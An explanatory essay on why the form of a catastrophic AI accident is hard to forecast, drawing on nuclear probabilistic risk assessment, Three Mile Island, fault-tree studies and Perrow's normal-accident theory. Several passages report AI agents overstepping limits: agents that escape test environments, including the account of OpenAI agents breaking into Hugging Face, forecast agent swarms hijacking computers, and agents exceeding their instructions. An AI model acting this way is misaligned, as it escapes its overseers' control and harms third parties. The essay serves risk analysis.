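# Why the form of a catastrophic AI accident is hard to predict, and how comparisons with past disasters can mislead

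## What it means to predict the form of an accident

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to cause a serious disaster, some of them within a year or two, but they disagree about what the disaster will be. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears a swarm of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools, for example by running code or using websites. In September 2026 he warned that such agents might take over the whole internet in as little as six months through a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects a "Chernobyl" that blacks out power or financial systems, according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher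 who had resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's warning, didn't describe a particular disaster but said that a super-advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us", as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports.

One person's answer can vary too. In Axios' *AI experts warn of looming catastrophes* (2023), Amodei's biggest near-term worry was a massive expansion of cyberattacks. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, he has elsewhere called easy access to biological weapons the threat that worries him most. Both statements may be true, since the nearest danger may not be the worst, but they don't settle which danger to prepare for.

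Experts also disagree about what a single kind of disaster would look like. For Axios' *The Big One* (2026), reporters asked seven former officials and security experts to describe a major AI-enabled cyberattack. Leon Panetta, a former US Defense Secretary, described attackers who turn off the lights and then disable the backup systems. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, worried most about hospitals. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, listed utilities, communications, healthcare, and logistics and travel, and thought the attack would hit one of them rather than all at once. Other former officials thought a run of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most confident of the seven. He said, "I think it's going to happen, that's assured," but added, "Maybe one year, five years? We just don't know."

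All of these people are either forecasting the form of an accident or declining to. The form of an accident is what fails, in what order, where, and how the harm reaches people.

### Accident, misuse and catastrophe

An accident is a harmful event that no one intended, whereas misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes roughly this distinction when he lists the loss of control over AI systems separately from their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

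Published schemes for classifying AI risk treat accidents differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives them their own category, which covers failures of the organisations that develop AI and is separate from "rogue AIs". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts accidents among the "amplifiers" that make every other risk worse, and uses "misalignment" for AI systems that pursue goals different from what people intended. On the plain definition, an agent that breaks out of a test and damages a stranger's computers has caused an accident whichever scheme is used, because nobody wanted the damage.

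The line between misuse and accident is less clear when a person directs an AI agent that then exceeds its instructions. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, gave Axios the example of a state that breaks into the systems behind another country's food and water supplies, loses control of an AI agent, and accidentally causes an outage. In such cases, it is easier to classify each harm separately than the event as a whole. If a criminal sends an agent to lock one hospital's records and it also locks the records of thirty others, the first hospital has suffered misuse and the other thirty have suffered an accident that began as misuse. Some cases will be hard to classify even this way. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

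AI companies seem to plan for both accidents and deliberate misuse. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* reports that executives are working through scenarios in which a cyberattack disrupts finance, internet access, electricity or water. In some of these, rogue agents escape from a testing environment, and in others malicious people exploit publicly available models. Either could cut off the water supply, but keeping criminals away from a company's models does nothing to contain the agents it is testing.

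The meaning of "catastrophe" varies. Grey and Segerie use it for harm that affects about 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, but from which humanity can still recover. They call a disaster without recovery existential. Chernobyl fell far short of the 10% threshold, as would many of the disasters in the forecasts above, and Grey and Segerie themselves class a regional power cut as a local risk. Yet one of their examples of a catastrophe is a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial systems, which could directly affect a tenth of humanity only if that nation were India or China. Most people who predict an AI catastrophe seem to mean, less exactly, a disaster that is at least a national emergency. That broader sense suits a discussion of form because blackouts and pandemics present forecasters with the same difficulty.

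### Likelihood, size and form

How likely a disaster is, how large it would be, and what form it would take are separate questions, and a person can have a firm view on one but little to say about the others. Hayden, for example, is sure about likelihood but vague about form. On size, John Halstead, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* in 2025 that perhaps the most expensive cyberattack in history was NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 and did $10 billion of damage. Very large attacks, he said, more often cost hundreds of millions. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Amodei's estimate of "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" for the swarm he describes, at least twenty times the NotPetya figure. In the same article, Greg Notch, the chief technology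 officer of the security company Expel, calls the idea "far-fetched", but someone could agree with him about the swarm and still expect a disaster of some other kind.

### Four levels of specificity

A prediction of an accident's form can be more or less detailed, and much of the disagreement about whether accidents are "predictable" arises because people have different levels of detail in mind.

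| Level | What the forecaster specifies | House fire |
|---|---|---|
| Accident class | The broad kind of accident | The house catches fire |
| Mechanism | The physical or technical process that does the damage | An electrical fault ignites something flammable |
| Accident sequence | The ordered chain of events from the first fault to the harm | The tumble dryer overheats at night, the lint in it ignites, fire spreads through an open door to the stairs, the smoke alarm has a flat battery, and the family wakes too late to get down |
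| Time and place | When and where it happens | 14 Mill Lane, the second Saturday in January, 3 a.m. |

Each row of the table adds detail to the row above, so it can't be more probable than that row and can be far less probable. Suppose a town has 10,000 houses, each with an independent 0.3% chance of catching fire in a given year. The town should expect about 30 fires that year, and the chance of having none is less than one in ten trillion. The fire chief can be almost certain about the accident class and still have no idea which house will burn. That isn't a failing on the chief's part, and it doesn't make fires unlikely.

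The chief can use a long record of fires to estimate how often fires happen and, usually, how often the common mechanisms cause them. AI forecasters have no comparable record because no AI catastrophe has happened, so people can reasonably dispute even the top row.

The forecasts already described are at different levels. Hayden gives a class, a loose window of one to five years, and Russia as a possible culprit. Amodei gives a class, a mechanism (the botnet) and a tighter window, but no sequence. Panetta comes closest to giving a sequence, in which attackers burrow into a system, cut the power and then prevent its recovery, but he gives no date. Forecasters do not always work down the table in order, and may put a date on an event without being able to describe its steps.

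### Risk spread over many forms

Some simple arithmetic shows why a justified worry and a wrong prediction go together so easily. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 10%, a round number that serves only for illustration, and that 40 mutually exclusive forms share this chance evenly. The probability of each form is then

10% ÷ 40 = 0.25%,

or one in 400. Most of the time, a person who predicts one of the forty will be wrong because no catastrophe happens at all. But suppose that one does happen. The person will still have named the wrong form 39 times out of 40. A 10% chance of catastrophe is far more than anybody would accept from an airliner, so this person was right to worry, and was also almost certain to name the wrong disaster.

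Forty is a reasonable count of the possible forms. Mandia's list has four sectors, and in each the cause could be either an escaped agent or a malicious user, which makes eight forms. If there are five technical ways into each kind of system (an invented number, and probably a low one), the total is 40. All 40 are cyberattacks, so the count doesn't yet include pathogens.

The even split matters more than the exact number. If one form accounted for half of the risk, it would have a probability of 5%, the other 39 would have about 0.13% each, and a person who named the leading form would be right in half of all catastrophes. Whether the real risk is spread evenly or concentrated in one form depends on the level of detail. The forecasts of 2026 lean towards cyberattacks as the class of accident but differ widely on the sequence of events.

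The same calculation shows how much refuting a scenario lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe. If Notch is right that the swarm is impossible, and the swarm was one of 40 equally likely forms, the chance falls from 10% to about 9.8%. If the swarm carried half of the risk, the chance falls to about 5.3%. A refutation therefore lowers the estimate roughly in proportion to the scenario's share of the risk, which may be very small even when the scenario is vivid.

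The list may also be incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples of malicious use are "only those we can foresee", and add that AI might help to create dangerous technologies that nobody can yet imagine. If the forty listed forms accounted for six of the ten percentage points and unlisted forms for the other four, ruling out every listed form would still leave a risk of about 4.3%.

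This does not make vagueness a sign of danger. The case for predicting an outcome confidently without knowing the details rests on a comparison with chess. A human cannot predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but can easily predict that it will win, according to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's review of the book explains that it separates "hard calls" about the path from "easy calls" about the endpoint. For example, an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, though nobody can trace the individual molecules.

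The chess comparison shows that a forecaster can know the outcome without knowing the path, but it does not by itself establish what the outcome of advanced AI will be. People expect Stockfish to win because it has repeatedly beaten strong players and because they know it was built to win. A player who moves at random is also hard to predict, but loses. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critics about whether advanced AI will steer towards an outcome that is fatal to people, and the unpredictability of its moves is not evidence either way.

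Failure to name the form of an AI catastrophe is evidence of neither safety nor danger. If AI were about to cause a catastrophe in one of hundreds of ways, most worried people would be unable to say which. They would also be unable to say if the worry were baseless, because there would be nothing to describe. Since the failure is equally likely in both cases, it doesn't help anyone tell which is true. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told Transformer that no database exists for the way people now use large language models, and that "we might feel safer than we are". She may be right, but the lack of a record is also compatible with a small risk.

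Failure to predict the details of an AI accident is little reassurance that one won't happen. It would be somewhat reassuring if competent people had searched for years for any mechanism by which an AI system could do great harm and found none. But they have found many, and the open questions are how probable each one is and what others they have missed.

### Why the form matters in practice

The form of an accident matters even though it is a poor guide to likelihood, because people usually design protection against particular events. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. The letter concerned hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure.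 A water company that acts on it will be better protected against hackers, but that will not help protect its customers against an engineered virus. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise propose different remedies for different sources of risk, including biosecurity and restricted access for malicious use, and audits and several layers of defence for organisational accidents.

Monitoring depends on the expected form of an accident because somebody has to decide what to look for. Sulmeyer fears that a user will ask a model to pick out vulnerable hospitals and then try to knock them offline. A developer can watch for such requests, but would probably miss an agent that entered a hospital's network during an unrelated task. Safety tests have the same weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, by a path that, according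 to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*, the test "did not anticipate".

Insurers need less detail. People buy flood cover without knowing whether their house will flood, as Down To Earth observes, and the insurer does not need to know which river wall will fail. But the policy has to state that it covers floods, and to set a price, the insurer needs some idea of how often floods happen. If an accident fits none of the classes named in the policy, the household may receive no payout.

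The problem is harder for lawmakers because a statute has to define what it forbids or requires. A bipartisan US proposal would require a kill switch for advanced AI systems, according to Digital Trends. A kill switch suits an accident in which a runaway agent operates on computers its developer controls, but is much less suited to a model that people can freely download. Experts also doubt that every AI system could be shut off.

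People deciding what form of AI catastrophe to prepare for have no past one to study, so they often reason by analogy. They apply what they know about a familiar case, called the source, to a new case, called the target. In the phrase "AI Chernobyl", the source is the 1986 reactor accident and the target is a future AI disaster.

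## How nuclear engineers listed accidents in advance, and what they missed

In the early 1970s, the American government wanted to know how likely a serious accident at a nuclear power plant was, but large plants were new and there were hardly any serious accidents to count. AI forecasters face a very similar problem now. Nuclear engineers used probabilistic risk assessment, in which they listed the accident sequences that might lead to disaster, estimated the probability of each step, and multiplied the probabilities. An accident followed less than four years after they published their results, so we can compare their list with what happened.

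### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers use an event tree to work forwards from a first fault. At each safeguard the tree splits into two branches, one where the safeguard works and one where it fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence.

Suppose that a fault in a plant's cooling system occurs 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The fault raises the pressure, so a relief valve opens to let out steam. The valve should then close, but with probability 0.02 it sticks open and the plant starts to lose water. The operators have to recognise this from their instruments, and with probability 0.1 they misread them. The frequency of the whole sequence is

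0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year,

or once in 5,000 years. (The numbers are invented.)

This calculation is correct only if 0.1 is the probability that the operators misread their instruments when the valve has stuck. An engineer who took the figure from ordinary days would be assuming that a stuck valve has no effect on the operators. But a stuck valve might produce misleading readings. If these confuse the operators eight times out of ten, the 0.1 becomes 0.8 and the accident happens 0.0016 times a year, or once in 625 years.

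| Accident sequence | Frequency per year if the valve does not affect the operators | Frequency per year if the stuck valve confuses them |
|---|---|---|
| Fault occurs, valve closes | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Fault occurs, valve sticks, operators understand | 0.0018 | 0.0004 |
| Fault occurs, valve sticks, operators misread | 0.0002 | 0.0016 |

The valve is as reliable and the operators are as competent in the last column as in the one before it. The accident is eight times as frequent because two steps are connected, and an engineer could get every part's failure rate right and still miss the connection.

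Engineers often get numbers like the valve's 0.02 from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes and joins those causes at "gates". *An introduction to fault tree analysis* explains that an OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, while an AND gate means all of them have to be present. If the valve can stick because it jams (0.015) or because its controls fail (0.005), the gate is an OR and the total probability is just under 0.02. If a plant loses electricity only when the outside supply fails (0.01) and the backup generator doesn't start (0.05), the gate is an AND and the two probabilities are multiplied to give 0.0005. Multiplying them has the same weakness as before, since a flood could bring down the power lines and swamp the generator together.

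Apthorpe applied the method to computers in *A Probabilistic Approach to Estimating Computer System Reliability*, which lists manufacturers' specifications, historical trends and on-call reports among the sources of failure rates.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In March 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met an adviser from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors. The commission wanted him to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of innumerable chains of failures among a reactor's thousands of safety components and add them up (Nuclear News, 2021). He thought fault trees, faster computers and a growing body of operating data had made this feasible.

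The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over as the regulator, published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its document number. The study examined two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. For each, Rasmussen's team started from faults such as a broken pipe, drew event trees from them, and used fault trees to estimate the probabilities of the branches.

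They most wanted to estimate the chance of a core melt. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and if water stops carrying that heat away, the fuel melts. The team put the chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Their ranking of accident classes was more surprising than the total. Regulators had concentrated on the worst leak they could imagine, a sudden rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and "transients", which are everyday disturbances such as a pump stopping, each contributed more to the risk of a core melt. These events are less violent but happen far more often. The team also found that operators' mistakes contributed substantially.

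Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but thought Rasmussen's team had claimed too much precision. A history on the NRC's website says they called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the "soothing tones" of the executive summary. They were certain that the error bands, the ranges meant to contain the true figures, were too narrow, but could not say by how much. They blamed poor data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty. The true figure could have been higher or lower than one in 20,000.

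*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) suggested that the bands were narrow because Rasmussen's team had set them using a procedure that produces overconfidence in experiments. In a variety of these, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the value fell outside them 20% to 50% of the time rather than 2%. Seven internationally known engineers were also overconfident when they predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges did.

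The NRC accepted the review's findings early in 1979, about two months before a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It publicly acknowledged that the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study had lent itself to misuse, and that the Reactor Safety Study had in some cases ignored or evaded cogent criticism. It also told its staff to use probabilistic methods with caution, an instruction that one official remembered as having "a chilling effect".

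### Three Mile Island

The accident at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the main pump supplying water to the steam generators failed. The plant's defences worked at first. With nothing removing the reactor's heat, pressure in the cooling system rose until a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically (Marsh, 2023, *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*).

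The rest of the sequence comes mainly from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). The relief valve should have closed after a few seconds but stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators thought it was shut. Backup pumps started supplying water to the steam generators, but somebody had left the valves on their pipes closed, and no operator noticed for eight minutes.

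Meanwhile the emergency system began pumping water into the reactor, as it should have. The operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. The operators concluded that the reactor held too much water, when it held too little, and cut back the emergency supply. The relief valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and about half of the core melted. Marsh's summary lists no deaths or injuries, puts the cost at $973 million, and classifies the event as a "near miss".

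Most of this had already happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open. According to the President's Commission, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency water supply, apparently because of the rising level. But the plant was running at only 9% of its power, and after about 20 minutes the operators stopped the leak by closing a second valve. There were no serious consequences. The incident was a precursor, an earlier and smaller event that shares part of its sequence with a later accident.

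Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company warned that operators needed clearer instructions about when to leave the emergency water running. The warning got lost inside the company, and the commission concluded that heeding it could have prevented the accident. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at the company's plants, and Babcock & Wilcox had not told its customers.

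Whether anyone had predicted the accident depends on how detailed a prediction has to be. Rasmussen's team had foreseen the class of accident, a small loss of coolant following an everyday disturbance, and had ranked it among the most important. They had also foreseen the mechanism, since their event tree included a branch for a relief valve that opens and then fails to close.

They were much less successful at predicting the accident sequence. Their analysis of human error dealt mostly with operators who fail to do something, such as opening a valve in time. At Three Mile Island the operators acted promptly and turned down a working system because they trusted a misleading reading. As in the worked example, the estimates for the valve and for the operators could each have been reasonable without including the effect of one on the other. The sociologist Charles Perrow later used the accident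 to argue that some systems will produce such surprises however well people run them.

The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox more or less foresaw the sequence. He could learn from what had happened at Davis-Besse, whereas Rasmussen's team had published two years earlier and had studied other manufacturers' plants. But the right warning is easier to pick out after an accident than before, when it is one memo among many. His warning also could not have shown when an accident would happen, and could at most have narrowed the place down to plants like Davis-Besse.

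The Three Mile Island accident revived interest in probabilistic risk assessment. The nuclear industry began to use the method after the accident, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), and in 1981 the NRC issued a handbook on fault trees that other industries also adopted. This response was reasonable even though the analysts had partly missed the accident, because they had come closer to predicting it than the regulators who were preparing for a large pipe to burst.

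### Predicted and observed core melts

By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, American commercial reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If the risk of a core melt was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, as Rasmussen estimated, the chance of one by then was about 2%. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, so Three Mile Island alone couldn't show that his figure was wrong.

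O'Reilly's *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear accidents, uses the longer worldwide record and counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one every 1,300 years per reactor. Risk assessments usually predict one every 10,000 to 100,000 years. On this count, cores have melted between 8 and 76 times as often as the assessments imply, and about 15 times as often as Rasmussen's team estimated.

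The economists Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, compare two estimates of the yearly probability that a reactor has what they call a major accident. The estimate is about one in 10,000 based on past events and about one in a million based on safety assessments. In a world with 400 reactors, the first would mean a major accident every 25 years, and the second would mean one every 2,500 years. Bizet and Lévêque stress that there is no agreement on the probability.

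One reason for the disagreement is that the count combines very different reactors. *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, lists several core melts at gas-cooled reactors in Scotland and France, along with Chernobyl, whose Soviet design differed from both those and American reactors. The list also includes melts in which no radioactive material escaped. We can learn little about an American water-cooled reactor from a fuel channel that melted in a French gas-cooled reactor in 1969, because the two have different pipes, valves and ways of failing.

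But rejecting every dissimilar case leaves few to count. If the reference class (the set of past cases used to calculate a frequency) includes only pressurised and boiling water reactors, it contains five core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Greifswald in East Germany and three at Fukushima in Japan. One tsunami caused all three Fukushima melts, so it isn't obvious whether to count them as three accidents or one. The standard statistical methods assume that accidents are independent of one another. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) argue in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents* that this assumption is false. Using a model that gives recent events more weight, they found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten. Simple counting gives an increase of under 40%,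 from 8 melts to 11.

Pooling can also make reactors look safer. The Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, disputed Lewis's criticism. Its review, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that Rasmussen's results were at most four times too optimistic and probably too pessimistic. A paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), argued from operating experience that the core-melt figure could not be too low. One of its data sets included US Navy reactors, which are smaller than those in power plants and have different designs and crews. The objection to counting French gas-cooled reactors against Rasmussen also applies to counting Navy reactors in his favour.

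The assessments were probably too optimistic for the world's reactors as a whole, but there is too little data to say by how much for any one design. The method is also likely to underestimate risk in general, because engineers add up the risks of the accident sequences they have listed, and any sequence they missed counts as zero unless they make an allowance for it.

### Why an incomplete list looks complete

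People might be able to make that allowance if they could sense how much was missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people can sense this in *Fault Trees*, using the example of a car that fails to start.

One group of college students saw a fault tree with six kinds of reasons a car might not start: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many fell under each branch. Other groups did the same with trees that left out three of the six named branches. The experimenters warned every group that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

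The students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems". One of the shorter trees left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, so those failures belonged under "all other problems" and its share should have risen to 46.8%. The students who saw that tree put it at about 14%. They attributed most of the missing failures to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which were still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

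The experimenters then tested professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the lay people were. When the mechanics saw the shortened tree, they should have put about 44% of failures under "all other problems", but they put about 22%. Expertise appears to help somewhat. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still did not adjust fully.

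The main cause seems to be that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and seeing a branch listed brings examples of it to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation against two others in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found it to be a broad threat to such estimates. Ambiguity about which category a fault belongs to made the estimates worse.

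These experiments show that an analyst's feeling that a list is nearly complete is poor evidence that it is. They don't show how much is missing from any real list, because the experimenters knew which branches they had taken out, and nobody can know which ones are missing from a list of reactor accidents. Car trouble is also an easy case. Most mechanics have seen many faulty starter motors and could have remembered one with a little effort, whereas reactor engineers in 1975 had to think of failures that had never happened, as AI researchers do now.

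### Risk assessment for AI

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set limits on AI risk similar to those for nuclear reactors, and that developers have to prove they are within them. It cites the NRC's requirement that new reactor designs keep the expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. Its illustrative limit for AI systems escaping human control is one in 100,000. For comparison, it cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei of a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI, which is at least 10,000 times that limit.

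Comparing a real AI system with such a limit requires an estimate of its risk. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) set out a method for making one, with a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. They changed the nuclear version because they think it depends on things that AI lacks. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, find out how often each one fails, and combine the results. Nobody can yet divide a modern neural network into parts like these. Its developers may also change its behaviour with further training or a new release. And an AI system, unlike a relief valve, can discover and exploit ways of failing that its designers never thought of.

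Wisakanto and colleagues concede that it is impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm, so they try to sample the possibilities widely. An assessor works through four categories: what the system can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects, what it has access to, and which parts of society or the natural world it could affect. These divide into smaller categories, down to individual hazards. The listed hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add others that suit the system they are assessing.

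To find them, the assessor takes one feature at a time and imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system, while everything else stays the same. For example, an assessor who imagined much wider network access than the developer intended would probably think of an agent that leaves its test environment and attacks someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. This exercise would identify the class of accident, but not necessarily the specific weakness that lets the agent out, which the developer has to know about to repair it.

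The method also covers two kinds of failure, in which a system causes harm by doing a task badly or by competently doing something nobody wanted. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the second kind to cause larger harms, and consider those harms harder to predict. Ordinary tests check whether a system does what its designers specified, so a system can pass them all while achieving its goal in a harmful way that no one thought to rule out.

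After identifying the hazards, the assessor traces how each could lead to harm, estimates its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the assumptions and uncertainties at every step so that others can challenge them. This avoids the false precision that Lewis's group complained about, but the bands widen quickly when steps are combined. If an accident has three steps and each probability is known only to within a factor of ten, the estimated probability of the accident may range over a factor of 1,000.

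Wisakanto and colleagues also give up some depth for breadth, because they say an assessor can rarely examine many threats closely. That is sensible if the greatest danger is overlooking a whole class of accident. It is less helpful for finding a sequence like the one at Three Mile Island, where the class was already on the list and the problem was how one step affected the next.

For dangers that no one has thought of, they recommend keeping an "ample buffer" in the estimated risk. This is better than counting the unlisted sequences as zero, but somebody has to decide how large the buffer should be. The mechanics made the same judgment when they filled in "all other problems", and they knew more about how cars fail than anyone yet knows about how AI could cause a catastrophe.

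The size of the buffer matters most when the limit is strict. Suppose that a developer lists 200 ways of losing control of its system and shows convincingly that their combined probability is one in a million, a tenth of the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest. If the ways it left out have a combined probability of one in 10,000, the true risk is about ten times the limit.

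## Failures that come from interactions and from gaps in knowledge

Careful engineers can fail to foresee an accident even when they have thought about every part of a system. They may overlook how the parts interact or be mistaken about how a part behaves. After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents caused by interactions. Another sociologist, John Downer, later described accidents caused by mistaken beliefs.

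### Normal accidents

Perrow set out his theory of "normal accidents" in 1984. In such an accident, everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade (Perrow 2012, *Getting to Catastrophe*). "Normal" here means inevitable in certain systems, not common.

The systems at risk have two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan or the operators can't see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to intervene. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. An assembly line is tightly coupled, since one stoppage halts everything, but its steps follow a simple sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so the failure of its sociology department won't immediately bring down the physics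 department. A nuclear power plant has both properties, so its operators may face a problem they don't understand and have no time to work it out.

The number of possible interactions in a system grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. An analyst who spent an hour on each would need about three working years. With 40 parts there are 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and 91,390 groups of four, which would take about 50 years. A reactor has thousands of parts. Most of these groups are harmless, but someone has to check them to find that out.

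Engineers can't dismiss the remaining combinations just because each is improbable. If a plant has a billion possible coincidences, each independent and with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident that year is about 63%. Downer argues that warning signs are little help because, until an accident happens, a sticking valve or an obscured light looks like any other minor fault in a working plant.

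An accident can happen without any part breaking. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a stray signal. The programmers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed. The software therefore treated it as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked correctly, so a fault tree that listed only broken parts would not have included this accident.

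### Safety devices as a source of failure

Engineers often respond to the risk of failure by adding a backup or an alarm, which is another part. Adding one part to the 20-part system creates 20 new pairs, 190 new triples and 1,140 new groups of four. In 1966, a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers had installed the zirconium as an extra safety feature. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that such precautions may create new categories of accident.

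The political scientist Scott Sagan found similar problems in the American nuclear forces. Warning satellites, bombers on airborne alert and command posts were so closely linked that a small fault could grow into a major false alarm, as Maas (2018) recounts in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (2016), Sagan concludes that the armed forces did better than anyone should reasonably have expected, and that the problems reflect "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

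Sagan later suggested three reasons why hiring more guards might make a nuclear site less secure. The guards may all fail from a common cause, each may leave the work to the others, or managers may take more risks because they feel protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Failure from a common cause is easiest to see in machinery. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs, so having three engines gave little more protection against that mistake than having one.

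These examples show that a safety device can cause an accident, but not that safety devices cause more accidents than they prevent. Bunn makes a similar point in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replying that Sagan's arguments show the number of guards needs careful thought, but not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Weighing the accidents caused against those prevented would require counting the disasters that backups have averted, which leave much less of a record than disasters that happen.

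### Objections to Perrow's theory

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They credited this record to habits such as treating safety as seriously as performance, learning from near misses, and letting junior staff act in an emergency. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranked sailor can call off a landing.

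Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations don't run the kind of system Perrow was worried about. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake, and divide the sky into sectors that barely affect one another. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing". If so, the organisations' success is consistent with Perrow's theory. It shows that well-run organisations can be safe when their systems are loosely coupled and well understood, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of system.

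But Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's conclusion that the most dangerous systems should not exist. They argue that he considered redundancy almost the only engineering remedy, although engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one or separate parts that don't need to be connected. The disagreement may have narrowed since. In 2012 Perrow recommended building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread, but he still wanted to abandon systems that could not be divided this way, such as existing nuclear plants.

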